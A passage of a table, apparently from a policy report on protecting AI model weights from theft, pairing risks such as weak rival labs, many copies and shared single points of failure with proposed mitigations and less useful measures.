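| Weakest target: rival labs with similar models | Thieves move to the easiest lab | A minimum level for all labs, or a credible threat to punish theft | Extra protection for one lab |
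| Many independent copies | Each new holder adds to the risk | Fewer copies, confidential computing and, later, weight modules | Attention to the worst holder only |
| Single point of failure: a chip or site that everyone uses | One flaw exposes every lab | Public inspection of the component, and layers from different suppliers | A rule that all labs must use the same product or building |
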